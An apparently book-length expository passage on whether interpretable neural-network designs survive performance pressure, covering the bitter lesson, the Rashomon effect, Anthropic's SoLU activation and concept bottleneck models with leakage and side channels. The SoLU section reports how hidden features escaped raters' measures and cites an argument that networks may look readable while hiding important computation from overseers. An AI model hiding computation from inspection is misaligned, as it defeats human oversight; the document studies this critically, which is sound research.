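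The readable models still had some superposition, with some concepts spread over several neurons that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, unlike weights in ordinary models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the cost of training as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

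Other restrictions reduce performance much less. Madsen and colleagues found that adding the concept layer to their language models brought a small performance penalty that did not grow with model size, although that design keeps its residual and so restricts the model less. A restriction can even improve performance. The constraint argument compares the best models that exist, but developers can only use the models that training finds. If a restriction matches the real structure of a problem, it rules out bad models and makes good ones easier to find.

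### The bitter lesson

Many image networks use convolution, a restriction that helps. It applies the same small detector at every position in the image. This is far more restrictive than letting each position learn its own detector, but it suits images because an object can appear anywhere in them. Developers have often imposed other structure that worked less well.

Richard Sutton (2019), who helped found reinforcement learning, argued from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually overtake methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. In chess, many researchers tried to program in an understanding of the game, but massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge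 of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton's last example is computer vision, where general methods overtook handmade features.

Sutton describes the same sequence in each case. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, because this knowledge tends to complicate the system and make it less able to benefit from more computation. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use it outperforms the system.

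The lesson applies to interpretability because the readable parts of a design are often the parts that reflect how people think. For example, a layer of named concepts may help by guiding what the model learns when data and computing power are scarce. With enough of both, the model could learn better concepts, and the named ones start to limit its performance. In the selection formula, r would become more negative as computing power grew. A change that loosened the readable layer might not be worth keeping in a small model but could greatly improve performance in a big one.

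Sutton's cases are about performance, though, and hand-built structure isn't necessarily readable. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, so some built-in structure survives. His cases also mostly describe one method replacing another, not developers adopting a readable design and gradually making it less readable.

General methods can produce readable results. CORELS used search to find its short rule list for predicting arrests, and more computing power makes that search more effective. Search and learning scale well whatever they optimize for, including brevity.

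A commenter raised a different objection to *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, which applied the bitter lesson to interpretability. The commenter argued that the parts of a large network have to pass results to one another, so training should favour internal formats that many parts can use. In studies the commenter cited, researchers took values from a language model's middle layers, applied the step that normally turns the last layer into words, and got readable words. On this view, pressure for performance creates some of the order that interpretability methods rely on. The original poster replied that the post had explored something of a worst case, but the two still disagreed about whether future systems would change too fast for people to keep up.

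### When many models are equally good

Under the constraint argument, the best readable model can still perform as well as the best model of any kind. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues argue that for a large class of problems, it usually performs as well or nearly as well.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given type that perform about as well as the best one. If that set is large and varied, some of its models are likely to be simple.

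Semenova, Rudin and Parr gave the technical version in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They treat each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. They then fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many good simple models as there are balls. A larger set has room for more balls, which raises this minimum.

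Interpretable models were about as accurate as black-box models on a dataset from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The task is to use 23 facts about people's credit histories to predict whether they will default on a loan. FICO released the data for a competition to explain black-box models because it believed no interpretable model would be accurate enough. An eight-layer neural network got 72.2% of cases right, and boosted decision trees, a method that combines many trees, got 72.3%. An interpretable model that adds up several small risk scores got 73.8%, and a single decision tree with seven endpoints got about 72%. These differences are about the size of the variation between test runs.

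The models also reached their answers in different ways. Scrambling one variable, an outside estimate of risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of a simple linear model by only 2%. In the selection formula, s is large and r is close to zero here, because the models differ a great deal in how they work and how easy they are to follow, while their scores hardly differ.

Rudin and colleagues trace the effect mainly to noise, or chance variation in outcomes. Two people with the same credit history may differ in whether they repay, and no model can predict that difference from the history. A complex model can fit these accidents in the training data, but it does worse on new cases. When developers notice this, they switch to simpler models, and among simpler models a larger share perform close to the best. Even if the process that produces the data is complicated, noise prevents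 a complicated model from exploiting it.

Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was comparing complex models with poor examples of simple ones. Decision trees at the time were built by a 1984 algorithm that chose one split after another without checking whether the whole tree was the best available. Modern computers can find accurate small trees in seconds. More computation has therefore helped interpretable models too, a point Sutton's essay does not consider.

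Interpretability can also raise accuracy directly. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than a simple linear one. The engineers could follow the simple model, so they could point out problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions. A team that compares benchmark scores instead lacks this source of positive r.

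The argument's proponents say it applies best to tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as records used to predict loan defaults, reoffending or hospital readmission. They also acknowledge that if a complicated rule determines the outcomes exactly, the Rashomon set can be tiny and may contain no simple model. Rudin treats vision and language as a separate class of low-noise problems and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there.

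Language is noisy in the sense that a sentence can usually continue in several ways, but language models train on trillions of tokens, so chance in individual cases largely averages out. Developers therefore face little pressure to switch to simpler models, which is the step that enlarges the Rashomon set. The other assumption also fails, because nobody knows of a class of simple models that comes close to a good language model, the way a small decision tree can come close to a larger one.

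A weaker version of the argument may still apply to neural networks. It requires only that some networks be more readable than others that perform equally well, not that the whole model be simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports image networks that match the accuracy of unrestricted networks while classifying by comparison with known cases or keeping concepts separate. Similarly, two language models in Steerling's training tests had the same performance but label ratings of 3.7 and 2.6. Mixed neurons that arise by chance also support the argument.

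Even where the Rashomon argument holds in full, it shows only that a good readable model exists. If one in a thousand of the equally good models is readable, a team that chooses by score alone has a one in a thousand chance of picking a readable one. Rudin makes the related point that a small change to the data or the algorithm can produce a completely different model with the same accuracy. A team could therefore start with a readable model, make a minor change and lose its readability without gaining any accuracy. On noisy tabular data, a team can protect interpretability with little or no loss of accuracy. This counts against the strong form of the claim but not the weak form, since the team still has to look for a readable model and check that each new version remains readable.

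## What happened to the interpretable activation function SoLU?

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a more interpretable kind of language model, but it performed badly. They fixed the performance, then found signs that the fix had brought back uninterpretable features. They reported all of these steps in one paper, so readers can follow the design from its interpretable form to its competitive one.

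### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many language models at the time used an activation function called GeLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined it as

GeLU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. An input of 4 stays at about 4, an input of 1 becomes 0.84, and an input of −1 becomes −0.16. Hendrycks and Gimpel favoured this rule over setting negative sums to zero because networks performed better with it.

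GeLU treats each neuron separately, so a network loses nothing by spreading a feature over several neurons. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax raises e to the power of each neuron's input and divides each result by the sum of the results across the layer. This gives each neuron a positive share, and the shares add up to 1. A neuron's output is its input times its share.

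Suppose a network represents a feature in a layer of four neurons as (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's share is 95%, so its output is 3.79, and the signal keeps almost all of its strength. If the network instead represents the feature as (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each neuron has a share of 25% and an output of 0.5, so the signal keeps only a quarter of its strength. Training therefore favors putting each feature on its own neuron. SoLU also discourages features from sharing a neuron because its output grows faster than its input, so a neuron that serves two features outputs more when both are present than the sum of its outputs for each alone.

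### The repair

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models that used it performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of loss.

The team then added LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard component that subtracts the average of a list of activations from each activation, then divides the results by the list's standard deviation. The researchers hoped it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier.

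Performance recovered completely. The team trained models with 10 million to 50 billion weights, and each SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent difference on the other benchmarks. Training slowed by less than 1%.

Elhage and colleagues came to believe that LayerNorm had also undone part of what SoLU was for. The arithmetic for four neurons shows how:

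| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

In the first two rows, SoLU keeps 49% of each strong input but only 37% of each weak one. LayerNorm then makes the two lists identical, which removes the penalty on weak activations. SoLU's penalty is much larger in a layer of realistic size. If all but two of a layer's 3,000 neurons have an input of zero, SoLU keeps about half of each remaining input when both are 12, but less than a thousandth when both are 1. LayerNorm again makes the outputs identical in these two cases.

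This happens because softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that the whole list has in common. So

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · eˣ),

and the later layers of the model never see the total.

Some of SoLU's effect survives, because x · eˣ still widens the gaps between neurons within a list, turning inputs of 4 and 1 into outputs with a ratio of about 80 to 1. In the third row of the table, the two weak neurons are active alone and stand out clearly after LayerNorm. In the fourth row, a strong neuron is active too, and the weak ones are only 0.03 away from the neuron whose input was zero.

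Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that their models had two tiers of features. First-tier features have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Second-tier features are spread thinly over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active. The researchers said LayerNorm let the second tier be "smuggled through".

The interpretability researchers who made this repair wanted to produce a readable model that companies would use. Training the largest models already cost millions of dollars, and the researchers thought it would be hard to persuade a company to spend millions more to reach the same performance. So they came under the same pressure as any other developer, and they adopted a change that raised performance before they understood why it worked. In the argument in five premises, other developers modify the design, but here the designers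 did it themselves. Unlike a team that looks only at the loss, they then checked how the change had affected the neurons.

### What the raters found

The team compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Three of the paper's authors rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 passages of text, highlighted to show where and how strongly the neuron responded. The rater had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest responses.

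In the models with up to 40 layers, raters found a rule for about 35% of neurons in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The gap was similar at each size, and with 240 neurons of each kind it is too large to attribute to chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. The researchers did not know why the benefit shrank, but they suggested that neurons in the largest model might represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

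The ratings don't show how much interpretability was lost by adding LayerNorm, because the team did not run the same test on a model with SoLU but no extra LayerNorm. It did test a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, which scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. By this measure, the extra LayerNorm alone appeared to make neurons easier to interpret.

The raters also looked where damage from the repair would be least visible. They saw activations from before LayerNorm, when second-tier features are still small, and judged only the strongest responses. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly and several others when it responds weakly, and they thought the measure was especially unreliable for designs that, like SoLU, try to make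 the strong responses clean.

### How strong is the evidence for hidden features?

The researchers looked for smuggled features directly by collecting examples of weak and strong responses, before and after LayerNorm. One researcher studied a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Weak responses were much more likely to have nothing to do with left or right after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm.

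At a 2023 hackathon, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried to confirm the smearing hypothesis in a one-layer SoLU model and could not (*Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*). They looked for neurons that were weak before LayerNorm but whose removal after it greatly increased the loss, and found no distinct group of them. They also looked at places in the text where the layer mattered a lot but no single neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations there more than elsewhere. They warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors, and they considered the question unresolved.

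*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared SoLU and GeLU models by feeding the output of one model's early layers into the other's later layers through a small trained connector, then measuring how much the loss rose. In models with three and four layers, putting SoLU activations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. The researchers took this as a sign that GeLU layers may carry more useful information. If they are right, LayerNorm may not restore everything that SoLU suppresses, even though benchmark scores recover.

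The arithmetic proves that LayerNorm can restore weak signals, and the check on the "left" and "right" neuron suggests that a trained model uses this effect. These studies did not measure how much of a large SoLU model's performance depends on it. The recovery in performance is indirect evidence that a substantial share does, but better training could explain part of the recovery, as the team had originally hoped.

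### A net gain or a false sense of understanding?

Elhage and colleagues judged SoLU an improvement despite the hidden features. They had previously made almost no progress in understanding the early layers of language models. In SoLU models, they quickly found interpretable neurons there, such as three that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and not in English. They could check some of their interpretations against the neurons' effects on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, one neuron responds to base64, a way of encoding data as a jumble of letters and digits. When active, it makes further jumbled strings more likely and ordinary English words less likely, as expected if it represents base64.

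The researchers also acknowledged that the remaining features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss those features and wrongly believe that they fully understood the layer.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in an online discussion of the paper that a model that only seems interpretable is more dangerous than one that plainly isn't. Pressure to be interpretable might lead a network to look simple in the parts people examine while its important computation happens elsewhere. Gwern compared this to CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to hide information about the original picture in its output.

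Gwern also applied the idea of selection to the research field. Researchers win citations, funding and tenure for methods that make models look readable with almost no loss of performance. A method that misses what is hidden in a network can easily meet that standard, so the field may end up favouring weak methods.

SoLU supports part of this objection. The version that matched ordinary models also had a route for features that the raters would not see, and the raters' measure did not reveal it. But the researchers had added that route themselves, and they described the problem in the same paper. Training also did not reward the network for misleading anyone, since the second-tier features looked small because SoLU shrank them.

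Whether SoLU is a net gain depends on what people want to do with the model. It helps researchers find examples of what language models represent, because more neurons have a recognisable meaning. But it may make it harder for an overseer to rule out a dangerous feature, because rare features are among the most likely to lack their own neuron. The false confidence that Gwern feared was not yet a great risk in these models, because raters still could not explain about 40% of the neurons. That risk would grow if a later design brought the share they could explain close to 100% by the same measure.

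### What became of SoLU

Anthropic's interpretability team gave up on this approach the following year. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team tried to train models without superposition, but that neurons still had mixed meanings even when only one could be active at a time.

They explained why using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token.

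- If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain whenever A occurs and has no loss. The other three-quarters of the time it guesses among three tokens, with a loss of ln 3. The average is ¾ × 1.10, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings has the lower loss, so training pushes the model toward it even without superposition. If this reasoning also applies to full-sized models, removing LayerNorm would not have been enough to give every SoLU neuron a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce language models with only single-meaning neurons. Their argument does not rule out partial improvements like SoLU's.

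The team instead began interpreting ordinary models after training, so nobody fixed SoLU's hidden tier of features, and other developers had no chance to modify the design in ways that made it less interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes SoLU as an early attempt whose main weakness was that features in superposition could still pass through LayerNorm. It also suggests that restricting one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, which is a reason to restrict the whole network, as weight-sparse transformers do.

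SoLU models remained useful for research. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automatic method for explaining neurons on a six-layer SoLU model because its neurons were more likely to have a single meaning. However, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this line of work applies only to SoLU transformers, which are uncommon, and fails to explain the more complex neurons in later layers.

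Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) used SoLU for a different purpose in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, a study of image networks small enough for cheap devices. They inserted SoLU followed by LayerNorm into several designs to see which ones depended on interference between features. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in designs based on MobileNetv2 and MobileNetv3 but by only about 1% in one based on ConvNeXt. The researchers inferred that the MobileNet designs rely on interference, which works poorly in very small networks, and used this finding to build a design that, as it grew, became more accurate than either MobileNet version.

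The inference is uncertain because LayerNorm may let interference back in and the insertion changes the networks in other ways. Hollard and colleagues also used a tool from interpretability research to find a better-performing architecture, not to make their networks readable. The commenter in the 2019 discussion had expected experimenters to do much the same.

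## What happened to models that predict through named concepts?

Concept bottleneck models offer more comparisons than SoLU, which only one team modified. Many researchers have modified them since 2020, usually testing each new version against older ones on the same data. These researchers have also developed several ways to check whether a model still uses the concepts it reports.

### The original design

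In a concept bottleneck model, a network turns an input x into concept scores, c(x), and a second part, f, turns those scores into an answer, f(c(x)). Suppose sun glare makes a crow's wings look brown in a photograph. The network gives "black wings" a score of 0.2, and f outputs the name of a brown bird. A birdwatcher notices the mistake and changes the score to 1, then f runs again and outputs "crow".

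Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape. Most later studies use the same photographs but different networks and concept lists, so accuracy can be compared only within a study. In all these studies, the researchers simulated corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the correct values from the dataset, rather than asking birdwatchers to correct them.

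Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in several ways. In independent training, the first part learns to predict concepts from photographs, while f learns to name species from the correct concept values. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

error on the species + λ × error on the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts count.

An ordinary network without concepts identified 82.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.0% for the independently trained bottleneck and 80.1% for the jointly trained one. Joint training therefore recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

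The bird results depend on how Koh and colleagues prepared the concept labels. The original labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings, even in a photograph that doesn't show them. The cleaned labels are enough to identify the species. Few real concept lists are that complete, and researchers made many of the later changes to cope with incomplete lists.

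### Soft scores and leakage

A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose crows and ravens have the same correct value for every concept on the list. A model that passes on only yes-or-no values can't tell them apart. But under joint training, the first part can learn to score "black wings" at 0.99 for ravens and 0.90 for crows, and f can learn that a score above 0.95 means a raven. Both scores round to "yes", so both count as correct by the usual measure.

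This is called leakage, which means the score carries information beyond the concept named in its label. Leakage also interferes with corrections. When the birdwatcher correctly sets "black wings" to 1 for the sunlit crow, the model now wrongly predicts "raven".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures of leakage. The first compares how much a concept's score reveals about the answer with how much the concept's true value reveals. For concept i it is

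[I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y),

or zero if that is negative. Here ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ is the true value and y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer.

With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.6 bits. If half of the species have black wings, the true concept gives 1 bit of information about the species. If the model's score takes four equally common levels, each corresponding to a different quarter of the species, it gives 2 bits. The leakage is the extra bit divided by H(y), which is 1/7.6, or 0.13. The second measure applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts, based on whether their scores contain more information about each other than their true values do.

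To test the measures, Parisini and colleagues trained models with different amounts of leakage and replaced all their concept scores with the true values. They then calculated how far each model fell short of the best accuracy the true concepts allow. On the bird photographs, the two measures correlated with this shortfall at 0.72 and 0.67. On images of skin lesions, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.41, so the measures predict the shortfall less well there.

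The problem may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. On one artificial dataset, the first of two models predicted the concepts with 99.3% accuracy and the answers with 99.0%, while the second scored 99.5% and 99.1%. A team comparing these scores would have slightly preferred the second model. But when all the concept predictions were corrected, the first model reached the best possible accuracy and the second fell 30 percentage points short.

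Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and when λ was too high, the models learned the task badly. Leakage was harder to reduce in models that passed on raw scores of any size instead of values between 0 and 1, because raw scores can carry more information.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the flaw is in the design itself. Training pushes each score to predict its concept, but nothing stops the score from carrying other information too. In principle, a single score could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the training objective.

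One experiment used computer-generated pictures of coloured objects. The models had to name each object's shape using concepts for its colour and size, which are almost useless for predicting shape. A standard concept bottleneck model still named every shape correctly. Versions that passed on only a yes-or-no value for each concept were right about 30% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The standard model's accuracy therefore came almost entirely from information that its concept labels did not cover.

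Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each concept score towards a fixed target for "yes" or "no", so the score can carry little other information. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all the leakage they measured in the coloured objects, but accuracy fell to 30%. On birds, with only some of the concepts available, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. A medium penalty left bird accuracy at 77.4%, but the reduction in leakage was no larger than the variation between training runs. Mild and medium penalties also made correcting concepts more effective. Without a penalty, correcting many concepts sometimes increased errors.

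The paper's title overstates the case a little, because a model that passes on only yes-or-no values does have a bottleneck. But the criticism bears on the argument's first premise, that an interpretable design exists. Koh and colleagues' paper included joint training, which was more accurate and allowed leakage. Developers could therefore lose some of the published design's interpretability without modifying it, simply by choosing the most accurate of the training methods it offered.

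### Adding a side channel

With leakage, the concept scores carry extra information. A side channel carries that information separately, in a residual r(x) made of unlabeled numbers, so the answer becomes f(c(x), r(x)). In the bird example, r(x) might carry details of the bill that distinguish a crow from a raven. Koh and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that a side channel makes it impossible to change one concept in isolation.

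In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such a channel. They trained f on correct concept values, which kept leakage out of the scores, and then ran three tests. The first gave the model the true concepts, the second gave it the concepts of a different, randomly chosen photograph, and the third swapped the residual instead. A model that relies on its concepts should do well on the first test and badly on the second. With a concept list as complete as the cleaned bird labels, swapping the residual should reduce accuracy only slightly. The table gives the share of birds that each model identified correctly.

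| Model | No changes | True concepts | Another photo's concepts | Another photo's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Side channel, statistically decorrelated from the concepts | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Side channel, with a penalty on information shared with the concepts | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The plain side channel raised accuracy by four points. When the concepts were swapped so that the model received a sparrow's values for a crow, it would usually still call the bird a crow, because the answer came through the residual. Testing with true concepts can't expose this, because they support the same answer as the residual. True concepts still helped a lot, so someone who ran only that test might conclude that the model had stayed correctable.

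The second test matters because it distinguishes the models in the last two rows. Both reached 96% with true concepts, but with another photo's concepts, one still got 60% right and the other only 19%. The penalty on shared information restored most of the model's reliance on its concepts, but removed three of the four points that the side channel had gained.

Zabounidis and colleagues also used the original, noisy bird labels. Without a side channel, accuracy was 47%, and supplying the "true" labels lowered it to 37%. A side channel raised accuracy to 76%, but the model then hardly used its concepts. Its accuracy was 77% when given a photo's true concepts and 74% when given another photo's. The bottleneck's good results on birds had therefore depended heavily on the cleaned labels. With the noisy labels, which are closer to what a developer would collect in practice, the side channel raised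 accuracy much more than it had with the cleaned ones, and people could barely improve the predictions by correcting concepts.

On another set of images, though, the same penalty made the model easier to correct without reducing its accuracy. The task was to sort pictures into 100 categories, and the only concepts were 20 broader groups. Accuracy was 11% without a side channel and 60% with one, whether or not the researchers applied the penalty. Without the penalty, the model with a side channel relied little on its concepts, scoring 59% when given the wrong group and 72% when given the right one. With the penalty, it scored 8% when given the wrong group and 83% when given the right one.

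Debot and Marra measure reliance on the side channel more directly. They run each model twice, once normally and once with the residual replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree. If the two answers differ for 40 out of 100 birds, the model scores 60%.

This score can be low even if corrections work well, because a model might respond strongly to "black wings" and still rely mostly on unlabelled numbers. Such a model may be good enough for fixing mistakes, but someone who wants to know why it answered "crow" would need a high score.

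Debot and Marra tested five side-channel designs on two tasks. The first was to judge attributes of celebrity faces, such as whether the person is young. The concepts were other attributes, such as grey hair, and were not sufficient for the task. The second was to add two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as the concepts, which are sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks. For addition, they relied on the side channel even when f was flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts.

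The researchers then trained models with a penalty for giving different answers with and without the residual. On addition, models with a flexible f stopped relying on the residual and stayed accurate. On faces, users could choose how much accuracy to trade for independence from the residual. In a model whose f was a simple weighted sum, the penalty moved most of the weight from unlabelled numbers to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections.

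Simple versions of f did worse on addition. A weighted sum can't express which pairs of digits make a given total, so these models used the side channel to do the arithmetic. Without it, they were very inaccurate. Making the last step easy to read had moved the difficult part of the computation into the side channel, which people can't read, even though the concept list was complete.

### Concept embeddings

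Another change replaces each score with a vector, a list of numbers. In a concept embedding model, the network computes two vectors for "black wings" from the photograph, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a score ĉ. It then passes on the mixture

ĉ · v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) · v⁻.

Setting ĉ to 1 selects v⁺. The network computes v⁺ from the photograph, so the vector can also describe the crow's bill, and the correction leaves that description in place. By contrast, correcting a soft score overwrites any extra information it carried. During training, the program makes random corrections to ĉ, so f learns to respond to them.

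Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared concept embeddings with a bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no values. With all 112 bird concepts, the embeddings raised accuracy only slightly, from 69.6% to 70.5%. With 22 concepts, they raised it from 47.9% to 64.8%, the same as an ordinary network. After the researchers corrected all 22 concepts, the embedding model named over 90% of the birds correctly.

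A user can therefore correct this model but can't read it the way the labels suggest. Parisini and colleagues argue that the extra information in the vectors is the main source of the model's accuracy. They also warn that embedding models with more leakage can respond better to corrections, so the correction test no longer detects leakage. Almudévar and colleagues looked for task-relevant information that the concept list lacked. Embeddings held more of it than ordinary concept bottlenecks on two of five datasets, and there was no clear difference on the other three, which included the birds. Embeddings also held about twice as much task-irrelevant information on the two datasets where the researchers could measure it. On one dataset, embeddings held more information about the missing attributes than an ordinary network did.

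The original concept bottleneck design, which used yes-or-no values, was interpretable in two ways, because the concepts accounted for the answer and people could use them to change it. When embeddings replace those values, people can still change the answer through the concepts, but the concepts account for much less of it.

### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and few people will use it. On this view, leakage is benign as long as the model keeps the useful information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes.

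Espinosa Zarlenga tested this with 22 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with the same concepts and 500 additional unlabelled numbers reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. When trained in the usual way, the larger model hardly responded to corrections of its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga then added a training term that penalises wrong species predictions made with all the concepts set to their true values. This made corrections work again without lowering accuracy. The term also made an ordinary network correctable, though its training did not directly reward its neurons for predicting the concepts.

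The model also seemed to use its concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in f. On average, the leaky model and the independent bottleneck shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent bottlenecks did. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can understand its answers. The leaky model was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the bottleneck was wrong, and the named concepts can't account for most of that difference. The comparison of weights doesn't settle whether people can understand the answers, because hundreds of small weights on unlabelled numbers can together have more effect than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga did not report how the model behaves when it receives another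 photo's concepts, the test that exposed the plain side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That is true if explaining means saying why the bird is a crow. But if f receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts completely determine its output, including its mistakes. An auditor may care more about that than the lost accuracy, while a birdwatcher who just wants the species would probably choose the leaky model.

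In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the defence. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had trained the model to do well after people correct every concept, but in practice they would correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues proved that a model can satisfy one of the two conditions exactly, and the other as closely as anyone likes, while corrections still do unlimited harm.

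This happens because f learns to interpret the concepts and the residual together, including the usual mistakes in the concept scores. Suppose sunlit crows often produce a low score for "black wings" along with a certain pattern in the residual. Then f can learn that this combination means "crow". If the birdwatcher corrects the wing score but the residual stays the same, f receives a combination that was rare in training and may give a worse answer.

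Verghese and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained with 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Models with Espinosa Zarlenga's training term did slightly better once all the concepts were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss rose above its starting value at some point. The researchers then added a second penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. This cut the share of orders with such a rise to 51.4% and reduced the worst increase by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

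The increases were mostly small even before the second penalty, so most corrections would not have ruined an answer. But after two rounds of repair, about half of the correction orders still made the model worse at some stage. Harm was also more common when the concept list was less complete, which is when side channels are most useful.

Marcou and colleagues try to remove the mismatch by changing the residual along with the concepts. Their model learns which residual numbers tend to rise and fall with each concept. When the birdwatcher sets "black wings" to 1, the model also adjusts the residual numbers linked to that concept. With 22 bird concepts, this design reached 68.2%, compared with 64.8% for both concept embeddings and an ordinary network. After all 22 concepts were corrected, it exceeded 90%.

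These results also depended on a training term that rewards correct answers after the concepts are corrected. Without the term, the model with 20 residual numbers still responded to corrections, though less strongly, but correcting the concepts in the model with 500 left accuracy almost unchanged. With the term, the large model responded as well as the small one. Marcou and colleagues corrected concepts only to their true values, so it isn't clear how often the new model's predictions would contradict its concepts.

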